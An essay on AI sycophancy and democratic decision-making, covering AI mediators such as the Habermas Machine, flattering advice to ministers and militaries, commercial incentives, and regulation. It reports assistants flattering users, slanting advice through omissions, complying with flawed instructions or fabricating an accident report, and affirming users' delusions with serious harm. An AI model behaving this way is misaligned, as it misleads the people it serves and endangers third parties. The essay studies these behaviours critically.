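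In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language model suggested less hostile wording to Americans arguing about gun control. People accepted the suggestions about two thirds of the time. When they did, participants found the conversations better and showed more respect for their opponents' right to disagree. In another study, adding a language model to mixed groups of Afghan men and women widened the range of ideas the women contributed.

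It is less certain that this sort of help leads to better *decisions*. Psychologists often study the question with a "hidden profile", a task in which each member of a group knows something the others don't and the right choice becomes clear only if they pool what they know. The task is a fair model of the school meeting, where the driver knows about the buses and the treasurer knows about the budget. Groups tend to fail at the task because they keep discussing what everybody already knew.

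In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates. In some groups, GPT-5 summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members to speak and argued for an alternative when the group was settling too quickly. The model wasn't told which candidate was best. With its help, 56.5% of groups chose correctly, compared with 32.6% without it. The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or privately to each member, so a private assistant can improve a group's decision if it isn't designed to please its user.

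Part of the improvement may come from agreement rather than better information, though. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with AI help were much more likely to be unanimous. Groups with private helpers brought up hardly more of the hidden facts about the best candidate than groups on their own (an average of 1.9 compared with 1.7). *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports an earlier, larger experiment with 281 groups and 1,475 members. A GPT-4o facilitator got people to share more information, but neither it nor human facilitators had a significant effect on what the groups decided.

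#### A machine for finding common ground

The best-known attempt to have AI mediate between citizens is the *Habermas Machine*, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024 and named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a number of group statements, for example 32. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the drafts, and an ordinary ranked-choice count of these predictions identifies the leading drafts. The members vote on those drafts and write criticisms of the winner, which the machine uses to produce a new set.

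*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a test of an AI mediator with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. More than 56% of participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterward. When incorporating criticisms, the AI gave minority opinions more weight than their share of the group, rather than simply reflecting the majority view.

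The second model closely resembles the reward models that probably make assistants sycophantic, since both predict what people will approve of. But the Habermas Machine has to produce statements that people who disagree with each other will approve of. A draft that pleased Pete by calling the parents hysterical would get a low predicted ranking from Joan. So training on approval need not produce the usual kind of flattery if both sides have to approve of the same statement. It could still produce a statement that pleases everyone by avoiding the question, for instance that children matter and money is limited.

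Some critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be organized to produce it. Palomo Hernández adds that whoever chooses what such a machine maximizes has already decided what deliberation is for. They have a point, since a town can deliberate well and remain split 60 to 40. But the machine's makers can reply that it only proposes a statement, which people are free to reject. A clear statement of what people share may also help them see what they are really arguing about.

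A more practical difficulty is that AI mediation may deter many people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* also reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was going to facilitate it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. If the skeptics stay away, the mediator will find common ground only among the people who remain, which is easier and less useful.

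Later work tries to reduce what participants have to do. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that even with a very fast mediator, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on, so it proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. This could bring in people with two jobs and no free evenings. But a representative that flattered Pete would repeat his mistake about the $300,000 in the discussion without questioning it. An honest one might hear about the three buses and support keeping the school, while Pete, who wasn't there, goes on believing that the town is wasting $300,000 a year.

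## Governments and armies that need to hear bad news

If Pete's town believes a bad estimate, it wastes some money. A defense ministry that believes one can lose a war. The philosophers Turner and Eisikovits argue that flattering AI endangers liberal democracies at this level too:

1. Liberal democracies have done well partly because their officials and citizens can identify unwelcome truths, share them and act on them.
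2. Flattering AI weakens this ability once officials rely on it for advice.
3. So flattering AI erodes one of democracy's advantages.

Experiments on the general public can't settle this argument, because it is largely about a few thousand people who make decisions for everybody else. An effect too small to notice in a national survey could still matter if one of those people is deciding whether to invade a neighboring country.

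### Is candor what makes democracies successful?

The military historian Victor Davis Hanson gives the example of Allied officers who criticized the strategic bombing campaign during the Second World War. Civilians criticized it too. In August 1941 a British civil servant, D. M. Butt, compared bomber crews' reports with photographs taken from their planes. Only about one in three of the crews that claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Bad news like this can make a campaign more effective without making it more humane. The Royal Air Force improved its navigation, but it also turned to bombing whole cities, which are easier to hit.

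Rulers who frighten people have trouble getting bad news. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the *dictator's dilemma* in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998): the more a dictator's subjects fear him, the less he can learn about what they really think, because his enemies praise him as loudly as his friends do. Frightened officials also hide failures. During China's Great Leap Forward, when tens of millions of people starved, local officials reported huge harvests that didn't exist. The economist Amartya Sen wrote in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that the government came to believe it had 100 million metric tons more grain than it did.

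It's hard to tell from such cases how much of democracy's success comes from candor. Sen also credited elections, since a government that lets people starve will probably lose the next one. And democracies have often fooled themselves. For years, American officers in Vietnam sent their superiors inflated counts of enemy dead.

Democracies win more of their wars than other states do. Open debate may keep their leaders from starting wars they would lose, or their armies may fight better. *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (Biddle and Long, 2004) tests the second explanation with data on 381 battles since 1900, 223 of which had complete enough records to use. Biddle and Long measured how many soldiers the attacker lost for each one the defender lost. The table compares battles in which only the attacker was democratic with battles in which only the defender was. Its percentages assume that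 Biddle and Long used natural logarithms.

| What Biddle and Long allowed for | Attacker's losses per defender lost, if the attacker is the democracy | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and weapons | 20% lower | 4% |
| Also schooling and recent coups | 10% lower, possibly by chance | 8% |
| Also culture | 44% higher | 42% |

Democracy looks like an advantage in the first row and a handicap in the last. The reversal depends on a crude measure of culture, each country's most common religion. One of the two most influential categories consists of the United States fighting Japan and North Korea, and the other of Israel fighting its Arab opponents. The battle records are also rough. Biddle and Long checked 33 entries against official histories and corrected six that were off by at least 20%.

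They conclude that the military value of democracy is "unresolved". Democracy deserves the credit for educated recruits and generals who don't stage coups if it produces them, but little credit if the causation runs the other way. Their test also doesn't measure whether democracies choose their wars more wisely, which is where honest advice should help most. Desch concluded in *Democracy and Victory* (2002) that democracy hardly matters for that either.

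Candor may still affect battlefield results through the other factors. In Biddle and Long's full comparison, attackers who had suffered more recent coups than their opponents lost about 49% more soldiers per defender lost. Rulers who fear a coup often purge their officers, promote loyal officers over able ones and stop units from communicating with each other, all of which can keep bad news from reaching them. The cultural traits that Biddle and Long discuss include how readily officers acknowledge mistakes. By holding these factors constant, they may have removed part of the advantage that Turner and Eisikovits have in mind. Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs* summarizes later work by Vipin Narang and Caitlin Talmadge, who found that governments that sow distrust in their own armies damage those armies' performance in war. But a coup is a very indirect measure of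 whether a colonel can tell a general that a plan won't work.

The safest version of the premise is therefore that governments and armies do better when bad news reaches the people in charge, whatever the form of government. This makes flattering AI a danger to a democracy, but it doesn't show that flattering AI erodes democracy's advantage over autocracy, because autocrats who use the same assistants will hear the same flattery. A dictator whose generals are too frightened to give him bad news might even learn something from a chatbot, which doesn't fear punishment.

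### Misleading advice made of true sentences

A general would soon replace an assistant that told him his tanks had fuel when they had none, but he would find it harder to catch slanted advice in which every sentence was true.

An AI system can hide a bias in the list of options it presents. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a targeting screen full of structures, with aircraft that have only minutes of fuel left. An AI system highlights one building, and the commander then considers only whether to strike it. Talbert is worried about speed rather than flattery, but an assistant that has picked up which plan a commander prefers could offer him three versions of it, and he would feel that he had chosen between real alternatives.

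An AI can also flatter officials by leaving out objections. There is good evidence that models differ in how they handle a user's opinion. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models. They first made each model pick a side, then asked it for advice as a user who leaned one way or the other. On the 50 questions about public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly supported whichever position the user leaned toward. Grok 4.6 tended to push its own position. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies. A ministry's choice of supplier could therefore determine whether its officials hear their own opinion, the model's opinion or none.

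The slant toward a model's own side was rarely explicit. Across all the topics, when users described a question as somebody else's dilemma, 46% of replies one-sidedly criticized the user's position if the model had picked the other side, compared with 16% if it had picked the same one. Of the replies that criticized the user's position, 85% presented no view as the model's own. For an elected government, this hidden slant may be worse than flattery, because nobody voted for the model.

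Summaries are probably the biggest risk in a large organization, because so much of what reaches the top is a summary of a summary. *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (2026), an article in an Indian military journal, warns that a system may include an unexpected possibility in its analysis but rank it too low for a commander to notice. Small losses also add up as information moves through an organization. If a warning has to pass through four layers of officials and each layer passes it on 90% of the time, it reaches the minister 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If assistants soften the wording a little at every layer, without anyone lying, and the rate falls to 80%, the warning reaches the minister only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

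Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, has worked out the military version of the problem in the most detail. *Digital yes-men* (2025), a summary by his employer, the Asser Institute, gives the example of an assistant that tells an officer a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. The assistant would need a cue to tell this falsehood, such as the officer asking "It's still clear, isn't it?" instead of how many people are in the building. Kwik therefore wants armies to train officers to avoid wording that invites agreement, and to train the models to challenge wrong assumptions.

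Kwik (2025) theorizes in *Digital Yes-Men* that sycophancy will aggravate officers' existing biases in the short term and make whole organizations trust AI too much in the long term. Both predictions are plausible, but Kwik hasn't tested them and offers them as a starting point for research.

### What officials have used chatbots for

Officials consult chatbots. In March 2025 *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. His questions included why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he used such tools, an admission covered in Il Blog di Beppe Grillo's *Quando il politico consulta ChatGPT, il caso del primo ministro svedese* (2025). He described using them for a second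 opinion, including on whether to think the complete opposite, which is a sensible question to ask a chatbot that flatters its users. That October, Major General William Taylor, who led the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters he had been using a chatbot to help him make decisions as a commander.

Many other cases are about wording. In November 2026 a photographer caught an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking ChatGPT how to make a speech "a little more emotive", as Lloyd (2026) reports in *No 10 says PM writes 'most of his own speeches'*. The government said it hadn't used the suggestions, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026). In October 2025 two American federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to draft rulings that contained serious errors. The errors in the rulings were failures of accuracy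 and checking, and nothing suggests that flattery caused them.

Hosford (2026) reports in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* that Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to members of parliament or the press. US security agencies, by contrast, plan to use AI to generate courses of action and advise commanders under pressure, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025).

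None of these cases shows an official making a worse decision because an assistant flattered him, and there seems to be no published measurement of sycophancy in a working ministry, court or headquarters. The closest tests come from business and law. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave four models three business problems with flawed instructions from the leadership:

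| Instruction | Models that challenged it | Models that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Treat 100 users in the first month as "broad market adoption" for a product meant to end global loneliness | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 |
| Move half of the customers from bottles to tubes without selling fewer bottles | Claude, Gemini | DeepSeek; GPT noted the problem but worked around it |
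| Invent a cause for an accident to meet a deadline | Claude, Gemini, GPT | DeepSeek |

Three of the four models refused to fabricate an accident report, but three also accepted a target that was merely silly. Most bad policies are more like the silly target. But there was only one scenario of each kind, so the pattern could easily be luck, and a model that accepts a strange definition from its boss may just be following instructions.

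The nearest evidence for courts is *DLawBench* (2026), which tests models as lawyers in consultations with clients. Models sometimes adopted a client's unverified story and used real legal knowledge to support it. The resulting memo covered the client's facts thoroughly but failed to correct them against what a court would accept. In a trial the other side's lawyer can attack such a memo, but nobody is there to challenge the assistant when a judge privately tries out a tentative ruling on it, or a detective tries out a theory about a favorite suspect. *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?* (Laperruque, 2026) raises this concern about the police but, again, argues for it without measuring it.

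Researchers also disagree about how much officials would trust the advice. Defense One (2026) reports on research at Wharton in which people relied on an AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Soldiers may be warier. *Black Box Warfare*, a study that Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to distrust its recommendations, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This is more reassuring about targeting systems than about flattery, because an officer who distrusts AI may still be glad when it agrees with him.

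The claim that flattering AI already weakens governments therefore rests mostly on analogy with experiments on private people, who discussed their quarrels or guessed at number puzzles, and with some histories of human flatterers. The evidence of unearned certainty in individuals makes the claim worth taking seriously. But officials have colleagues, files and rivals, unlike the people in those experiments, and the difference could matter a great deal. A ministry could test the claim fairly cheaply by giving half of its policy teams an ordinary assistant and half a candid one, having both groups brief senior officials on proposals with known flaws, and counting how many of the flaws those officials hear about.

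### Auditors, opponents and human flatterers

Democracies don't depend on one minister's judgment. They also have auditors, opposition parties, newspapers and expert reviewers, many of whom would be glad to find a mistake. Suppose there are three such outside checks, each independently catches a given mistake half the time, and the warning also has to pass up through the four layers of officials. All these numbers are again invented.

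| | The warning reaches the minister through officials | Somebody catches the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Candid assistants in the ministry | 66% | 96% |
| Flattering assistants in the ministry | 41% | 93% |
| Flattering assistants everywhere, with each outside check down to 30% | 41% | 80% |

Flattery inside the ministry causes a loss of only three percentage points when outside checks are healthy, but a dictator with no such checks would lose the full 25. This is a strong reply, and it suggests that flattering AI is more dangerous to autocracies than to democracies, the reverse of what Turner and Eisikovits fear.

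Auditors and journalists may not remain independent checks on government, because they use assistants too, and an assistant that missed a flaw when a minister used it may miss the same flaw when they do. These checks are also slow. An auditor who reports after two years can still save the rest of a housing budget, but that is too late to stop a missile that has already been launched.

Human subordinates also flatter, and did so long before AI. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied flattery because national leaders so often overestimate their chances of success, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. He and Scott Page describe a *rational sycophant*, an adviser who supports plans he expects to do harm even though he would get as much credit for good advice as blame for bad. Their explanation, reprinted by the Living Library, is that some plans usually succeed a little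 and occasionally fail catastrophically.

Suppose an invasion has a 90% chance of a small gain, worth 1, and a 10% chance of a disaster, worth −20. On average it loses 1.1 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20). But an adviser who wants to look right will support it, because it will succeed nine times out of ten. Even afterward, the leader will usually find it hard to tell him from a wise adviser.

A chatbot has no promotion to win and no boss who can punish it with a transfer, so it could well be more candid than a colonel. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude from their experiment that current AI advice tends to improve judgment despite its sycophantic language, although their participants were ordinary adults making small decisions. But preference training can encourage flattery much as career incentives do, because people usually rate a reply when they read it, long before anyone knows whether, for example,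 an invasion succeeded. Human advisers can also resign in protest or tell a parliamentary committee what they told the minister, which a chatbot normally can't do.

A minister can also get a strong case against her policy by telling the government's assistant, in one sentence, to object. This should work better than one might expect. When Pradhan and colleagues asked the six models to argue for a stated side, all of them argued either side almost fully as asked (3.87 on average, where 4 would mean following the request completely), with almost no trace of the side they had picked themselves.

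An AI assistant ordered to object to a leader's policy would object just as fluently to a good one, so its objections alone are no more informative than its praise. Somebody still has to check whether they are true. The leaders who most need to give this order are also the least likely to think of it. A standing rule would help, such as requiring every AI summary sent to a minister to include the strongest objection and the page on which to find it. Kwik likewise thinks that better design can never remove sycophancy completely, so armies will need procedures for dealing with the sycophancy that remains.

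### A minister asks about her own policy

Suppose Helen, a housing minister, has announced a grant of £20,000 for each of 50,000 first-time buyers, at a cost of £1 billion. On page 41 of a sixty-page report, her department's economists estimate that sellers will raise their prices and end up with £16,000 of each grant. If they are right, the government is spending £1 billion to give first-time buyers £200 million of help, and everyone who buys without a grant will pay more.

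Three days after the announcement, Helen pastes the report into an assistant, mentions that the policy has been very well received, and asks for a one-page assessment. The reply says that the grant will help buyers who struggle to save a deposit. It notes that effects on prices "will need monitoring" and gives three options for when to pay the money: when the buyer applies, when the bank approves the mortgage or when the sale goes through. All of this is accurate, but the page leaves out the £16,000 and doesn't suggest limiting the grant to newly built homes, which might encourage builders to build more of them.

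As with Maya's plan, the extent of the harm depends on what the assistant replaced. If Helen asked it *instead of* spending ten minutes with her chief economist, she missed the most important number in the report as a result.

That afternoon an opposition member says in parliament that the grant is a gift to sellers. In the table, this would count as a catch by the outside check. But Helen, like Pete before the town meeting, thinks her view has already passed a test, so she dismisses the remark as party politics. The table treats the checks as separate from the advice, but flattery can also weaken a check by making the person being criticized less willing to listen. This may be the most serious way flattery could damage a government. It is also a guess, because no one has run an experiment that gave officials flattering advice and then tracked how they treated their critics.

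As Maya could with her dog-grooming plan, Helen's staff could have submitted the report again in a new conversation and presented it as the opposition's idea. If the £16,000 had appeared in the first paragraph of the new assessment, they would have known not to trust the first one. They could also have asked for the expected price rise in pounds, because it is harder to be vague about a number than about an "effect".

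The timing is the most awkward part. Limiting the grant to new homes, which would have meant changing a paragraph before the announcement, now means telling thousands of people already looking at older houses that they won't get the money. Helen has more reason than before to want good news, and her message to the assistant makes clear which answer she would like.

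## The power to please citizens and what a liberal state may do about it

A minister who believes her flatterers gives them some of her power, and political writers have long feared that a whole people can do the same. In Plato's *Gorgias*, written around 380 BC, Socrates calls rhetoric a kind of flattery and compares it to cookery posing as medicine. Like a cook who knows what tastes good but not what keeps people healthy, an orator knows what pleases a crowd but not what is just. Socrates imagines a pastry cook prosecuting a doctor before a jury of children. Nothing the doctor says will help him, because he has cut them, burned them and given them bitter medicine, while the cook has given them sweets.

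Alexis de Tocqueville thought democracy led people to flatter the majority as courtiers flatter a king. American writers and politicians didn't say "Sire", he wrote in *Democracy in America* (1835), but they praised the people's wisdom just as devotedly. The majority therefore lived in constant self-applause, and Americans could learn certain truths only from foreigners or from experience.

In *Flattery and the History of Political Thought* (2018), the political theorist Daniel Kapust distinguishes self-serving flattery that harms its target from the strategic kind that weaker people use to cope with those who have power over them. An AI company is much stronger than Maya or Pete, who can't see how it trains its model, but it depends on its customers as a group, much as a politician depends on voters. Its assistant can also tell Joan and Pete opposite things in private, whereas a politician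 who flatters a crowd has to say the same thing to everyone, and his opponents can hear it and answer.

### Power that nobody has to use

More than a billion people use AI, and a few companies make the assistants that most of them rely on. A company could use its users' trust to keep them as customers, sell them things or steer their opinions.

The power to steer looks fairly small so far, and probably too small for a company to swing an election. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that when Rathje and colleagues told a chatbot to validate people's political views, one short conversation made participants' attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. In Velez and colleagues' trial, eight weeks of covert argument hardly changed opinion.

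Some philosophers object to power even when nobody uses it. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) calls such power *domination*. One person dominates another when he can interfere in the other's choices as he pleases and nothing effectively checks him. A slave with a kind master may never be whipped, but he has to hope that the master stays kind. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, so a company could dominate people without forcing them to do anything.

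The GPT-4o episode fits this description quite well. In April 2025 OpenAI changed how its assistant talked to hundreds of millions of people, then reversed the change a few days later. The reversal was a good decision, but users had no more say in it than in the original change.

The comparison with a slave fits poorly in another respect, because a slave can't leave, whereas Maya can cancel her subscription and choose an assistant that flatters less. OpenAI also withdrew its update after people ridiculed it online, so public criticism is some check on the company. But leaving protects only those who notice the flattery, and it becomes harder as an assistant collects years of a user's history. ChatGPT has had a memory of past conversations since 2024, turned on by default, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI.

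On balance, users face a mild form of domination, much milder than what a worker faces when his boss can fire him at will. The idea of domination is still useful for choosing remedies. A kinder company would leave users just as dependent on its goodwill, so they also need outside tests, courts, and competitors they can easily switch to.

Whether this power endangers democracy depends on whether democracy means its institutions, such as elections and parliaments, or the values they serve. Those values include citizens taking part in decisions that bind them, knowing whom they have trusted to make the other decisions, and thinking and speaking freely. If an assistant persuaded half the voters in Pete's town that they needn't listen to the bus driver, the town could still count every vote on the school honestly, but its citizens would have governed themselves less well.

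There is no good evidence that flattering AI has damaged a democratic institution anywhere. Damage to democratic values is more plausible because it can happen one conversation at a time. That claim is also harder to disprove, since critics can always see a loss of self-government in opinions they dislike, so anyone who makes it should say what they would expect to find if it were false.

### Does flattery pay?

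In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that ads wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would label ads and keep them separate from the answers, and that it wouldn't sell users' data to advertisers. It also said it would keep ads away from topics such as health and politics, and that it doesn't optimize for the time people spend in ChatGPT.

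Suppose Maya's assistant calls her plan excellent and an ad for van loans appears underneath. The lender hasn't influenced the answer, so the company has kept its promise. But Maya is more likely to click on the ad than if the assistant had told her to redo her schedule. If a company ever trained its model on revenue, even indirectly, the model could learn to encourage purchases.

Ads can also make long conversations more profitable for the company. With a flat subscription, each extra message adds computing costs but no revenue, while with ads it can earn money. To check whether the free, ad-supported version flatters users more, an auditor could send the same business plans to the free and paid versions and compare the praise.

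Flattery would be profitable even if it made customers only slightly more loyal. If 5% of customers cancel a $20 subscription each month, the average customer stays for 20 months (1 ÷ 0.05) and pays $400. If flattery cut cancellations to 4%, the average customer would stay for 25 months and pay $500.

I have no need to defend those figures as realistic, because only the companies know the real ones.

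In Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), three former federal consumer-protection officials suggest asking each company whether it has run A/B tests comparing how many users stay or upgrade to a paid account when given a more or less sycophantic version. The results would be better evidence of whether flattery is profitable than outside experiments, which have had mixed results. In those experiments, people prefer flattery to criticism but don't seem to want more of it than they already get.

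The Florida attorney general's complaint alleges that OpenAI makes money because ChatGPT affirms whatever users tell it and draws them deeper into delusions. One of its examples is Allan Brooks, who came to believe that he had broken modern cryptography. ChatGPT told him he would need a paid subscription to work out his theory fully, and he bought one immediately. A former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the chat logs found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

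Brooks's case shows that flattery can sell a subscription, but not that OpenAI designed the flattery for that purpose. The complaint describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI rolled out in 2025, but researchers had already found it in several companies' assistants by 2023. The complaint also cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That proves little by itself, since the right answer to many questions is yes.

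A group of Attorneys General (2025) gave a more cautious account in a letter to thirteen AI companies in December 2025. They wrote that relying too heavily on users' ratings can make a model more sycophantic in ways its developer didn't intend. Florida's attorney general signed the letter six months before suing.

If flattery is mostly an accident of training, companies should be able to reduce it, and there are signs that they can. Under Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and shouldn't flatter people or try to make them rely on it more than is good for them. Writing down a principle doesn't ensure that a model follows it, however, and Anthropic's own data still show some sycophancy in ordinary conversations with Claude.

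Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google provide better evidence in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023). They briefly trained models further on simple artificial examples in which the truth of a statement didn't depend on the user's opinion of it. Afterward the models repeated users' opinions significantly less often, even on prompts that weren't in the training. But a deferential tone or a tactful omission will be harder to train away than repeated opinions, which are easy to measure, because experts disagree about whether such tone and omissions are sycophantic.

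The claim that sycophancy is unusually hard to remove confuses a technical difficulty with a commercial one. The technical difficulty looks manageable for the cruder forms of sycophancy. The commercial difficulty may be serious, and OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o for paying customers suggests that it sometimes is, but nobody outside the companies can say how much money they would lose by removing sycophancy.

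### The liberal objection

Even if companies do profit from flattery, it doesn't follow that a government should stop them. The objection runs:

1. Adults may choose their own company, including company that flatters them.
2. The state shouldn't rank ways of life, so it can't treat a life among candid friends as better than one spent with agreeable software.
3. A chatbot's words may be protected speech.
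4. So the state shouldn't restrict flattering assistants for adults.

Mill gave the classic defense of the first premise in *On Liberty*, where he argued that a man's own good is not a sufficient reason to force him to do anything. Tocqueville gave a political reason in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), where he warned of a mild, watchful government that would look after its citizens so thoroughly that they never grew up. A government that protected adults from flattery would fit that description.

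The second premise rules out less than it seems to. It rules out a law that makes assistants urge lonely people to go out and meet someone, because that would favor one way of life over another. But it allows a rule against telling Maya that eighteen hours of grooming fits into a working day, because a false schedule is no use to her whatever kind of life she wants. Some liberals reject the premise. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a government may promote worthwhile ways of life, preferably without coercion.

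American courts have barely begun to consider the third premise. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a lawsuit against Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI, to go ahead over a 14-year-old's suicide. She wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, and companies can reasonably reply that readers have a right to receive words even if no person wrote them.

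A ban on flattery would also let an assistant call Maya's plan weak but not excellent, and American courts are very suspicious of laws that favor one opinion over its opposite. They give advertising less protection than other speech, and they give misleading advertising none. It is therefore much safer for a state to challenge a company's promise of honest advice than the advice itself.

### Where the objection gives way

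The objection is about adults, so it doesn't apply to rules about children. Children are still learning what to expect from other people, and few people think they should be entirely free to choose their company. The Florida complaint cites Andrew Clark, a Boston University psychiatrist who tested how chatbots respond to distressed adolescents. In 90% of cases, the chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month without human contact, and in 30% they supported dating an older teacher.

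These figures describe the chatbots rather than their effects on the children who use them, and the main experiments on flattery had adult participants. The figures still support requiring companies to test their products for young users and to turn off the most manipulative features for them. They don't justify much restriction on adults, who may have to prove their age to use an assistant if the rules for children are strict. The law also limits what states can restrict for minors. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors.

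Hidden defects weaken the first premise for adults too. Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, we may seize him and turn him back without infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows the danger, we may only warn him. Maya is like the man who doesn't know the danger, since people often can't tell a sycophantic reply from an objective one. This argument supports making companies publish what they know and punishing them for false claims about their products, but not banning an assistant that openly offers only compliments.

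The right to choose one's own companions doesn't extend to harming someone else. The Florida complaint describes Stein-Erik Soelberg, who suspected his 83-year-old mother of poisoning him. It alleges that ChatGPT told him he wasn't crazy and treated her annoyance about a printer as a sign that she was protecting a surveillance device. He killed her and then himself. She hadn't chosen the chatbot, and a company that could have foreseen such a death should have to answer for it in court.

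Ruth didn't choose Daniel's chatbot either, but we don't let people sue a brother's friends for taking his side. Harm to third parties therefore supports liability when the injury is serious and foreseeable, but not whenever a chatbot's user fails to apologize to someone.

Deliberation is also partly a *public good*, meaning something that benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it. Suppose a wrong decision about the school would cost the town's 1,000 households a total of $300,000. If Pete is one of 101 voters and the other 100 are each equally likely to vote either way, his vote has about an 8% chance of deciding the result. Voting correctly is then worth an average of $24,000 to the town (8% of $300,000) but only $24 to Pete's household, so he has little selfish reason to put up with an assistant that argues with him.

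That is a good reason to spend public money on research, civic education and candid assistants for schools and government offices, but a poor reason to let officials decide which opinions are the product of flattery. Helen would be tempted to conclude that her critics' supporters had been listening to sycophantic chatbots, and citizens would be subject to a minister's unchecked power instead of a company's.

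### How the measures compare

Published audits look like the best place to start, because they don't restrict anyone's speech or choices. The attorneys general asked companies to accept independent audits that regulators could review, and to let outsiders test models before release and publish the results without the company's approval. Such tests are affordable, because an auditor would need only about 700 test conversations per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a sycophancy rate of 10% from one of 15%.

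Choosing what to test is difficult. Models rank differently on different tests, so a company could advertise whichever result suited it. It could also train its model to pass a particular test without making it more candid elsewhere. Auditors should use several tests and keep some of the questions secret.

Disclosure is even less burdensome but may do very little. The attorneys general wanted a warning permanently visible on the screen where people type, but the labels in the trial described earlier didn't weaken the chatbot's influence. A warning that stated how often the assistant approves bad plans might work better, though nobody has shown that it would. Maya can't do much with "this assistant may be overly agreeable", but if she read that it had approved 85% of the plans that experts considered bad, she would know roughly how far to discount its praise. The letter also asked companies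 to notify people who had already received harmful sycophantic replies. Such a notice could reach them while they still had time to reconsider.

User settings respect choice most directly. *Artificial Sweeteners* (Winecoff, 2025) describes a proposal from researchers at Harvard and the University of Montréal for "antagonistic" AI, which challenges people who have agreed to it, as a debating partner or a therapist might. Winecoff warns that people may stop using an assistant that seems constantly combative. The people who most need a challenge are also the least likely to ask for one, so the default matters a great deal. A candid default with an encouraging mode that anyone can turn on would suit most liberals, because people who knowingly want praise could still get it.

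Unlike settings and warnings, liability can make flattery unprofitable. In the subscription example, flattery earned $100 per customer, so it would stop being profitable if one customer in ten won $1,000 in damages. But very few people would sue, and fewer would win, because they would have to show that the flattery caused their loss. Maya would find this hard to show because her brother-in-law was also urging her on. Liability therefore works best for severe injuries with detailed chat logs. It can also make companies too cautious, so that an assistant answers a grieving man with a telephone number and a disclaimer. It has little effect on models that people download and run on their own computers.

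Education is the least intrusive measure and has the least evidence behind it. Schools could teach pupils to submit the same essay to a chatbot twice, once as their own and once as a rival's. This takes five minutes and shows them the flattery more convincingly than a lecture would. But leaving the whole job to users would be unfair, so the state should also inspect the AI systems.

### Statutes and lawsuits

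Most of the new American laws concern *companion chatbots*, which build a continuing, humanlike relationship with the user. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states that had enacted such laws by mid-2026. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell people that they are talking to a machine if they might reasonably think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). Colorado's law concerns minors and forbids giving them points or rewards to keep them engaged, according to The Gazette's *Governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors* (2026).

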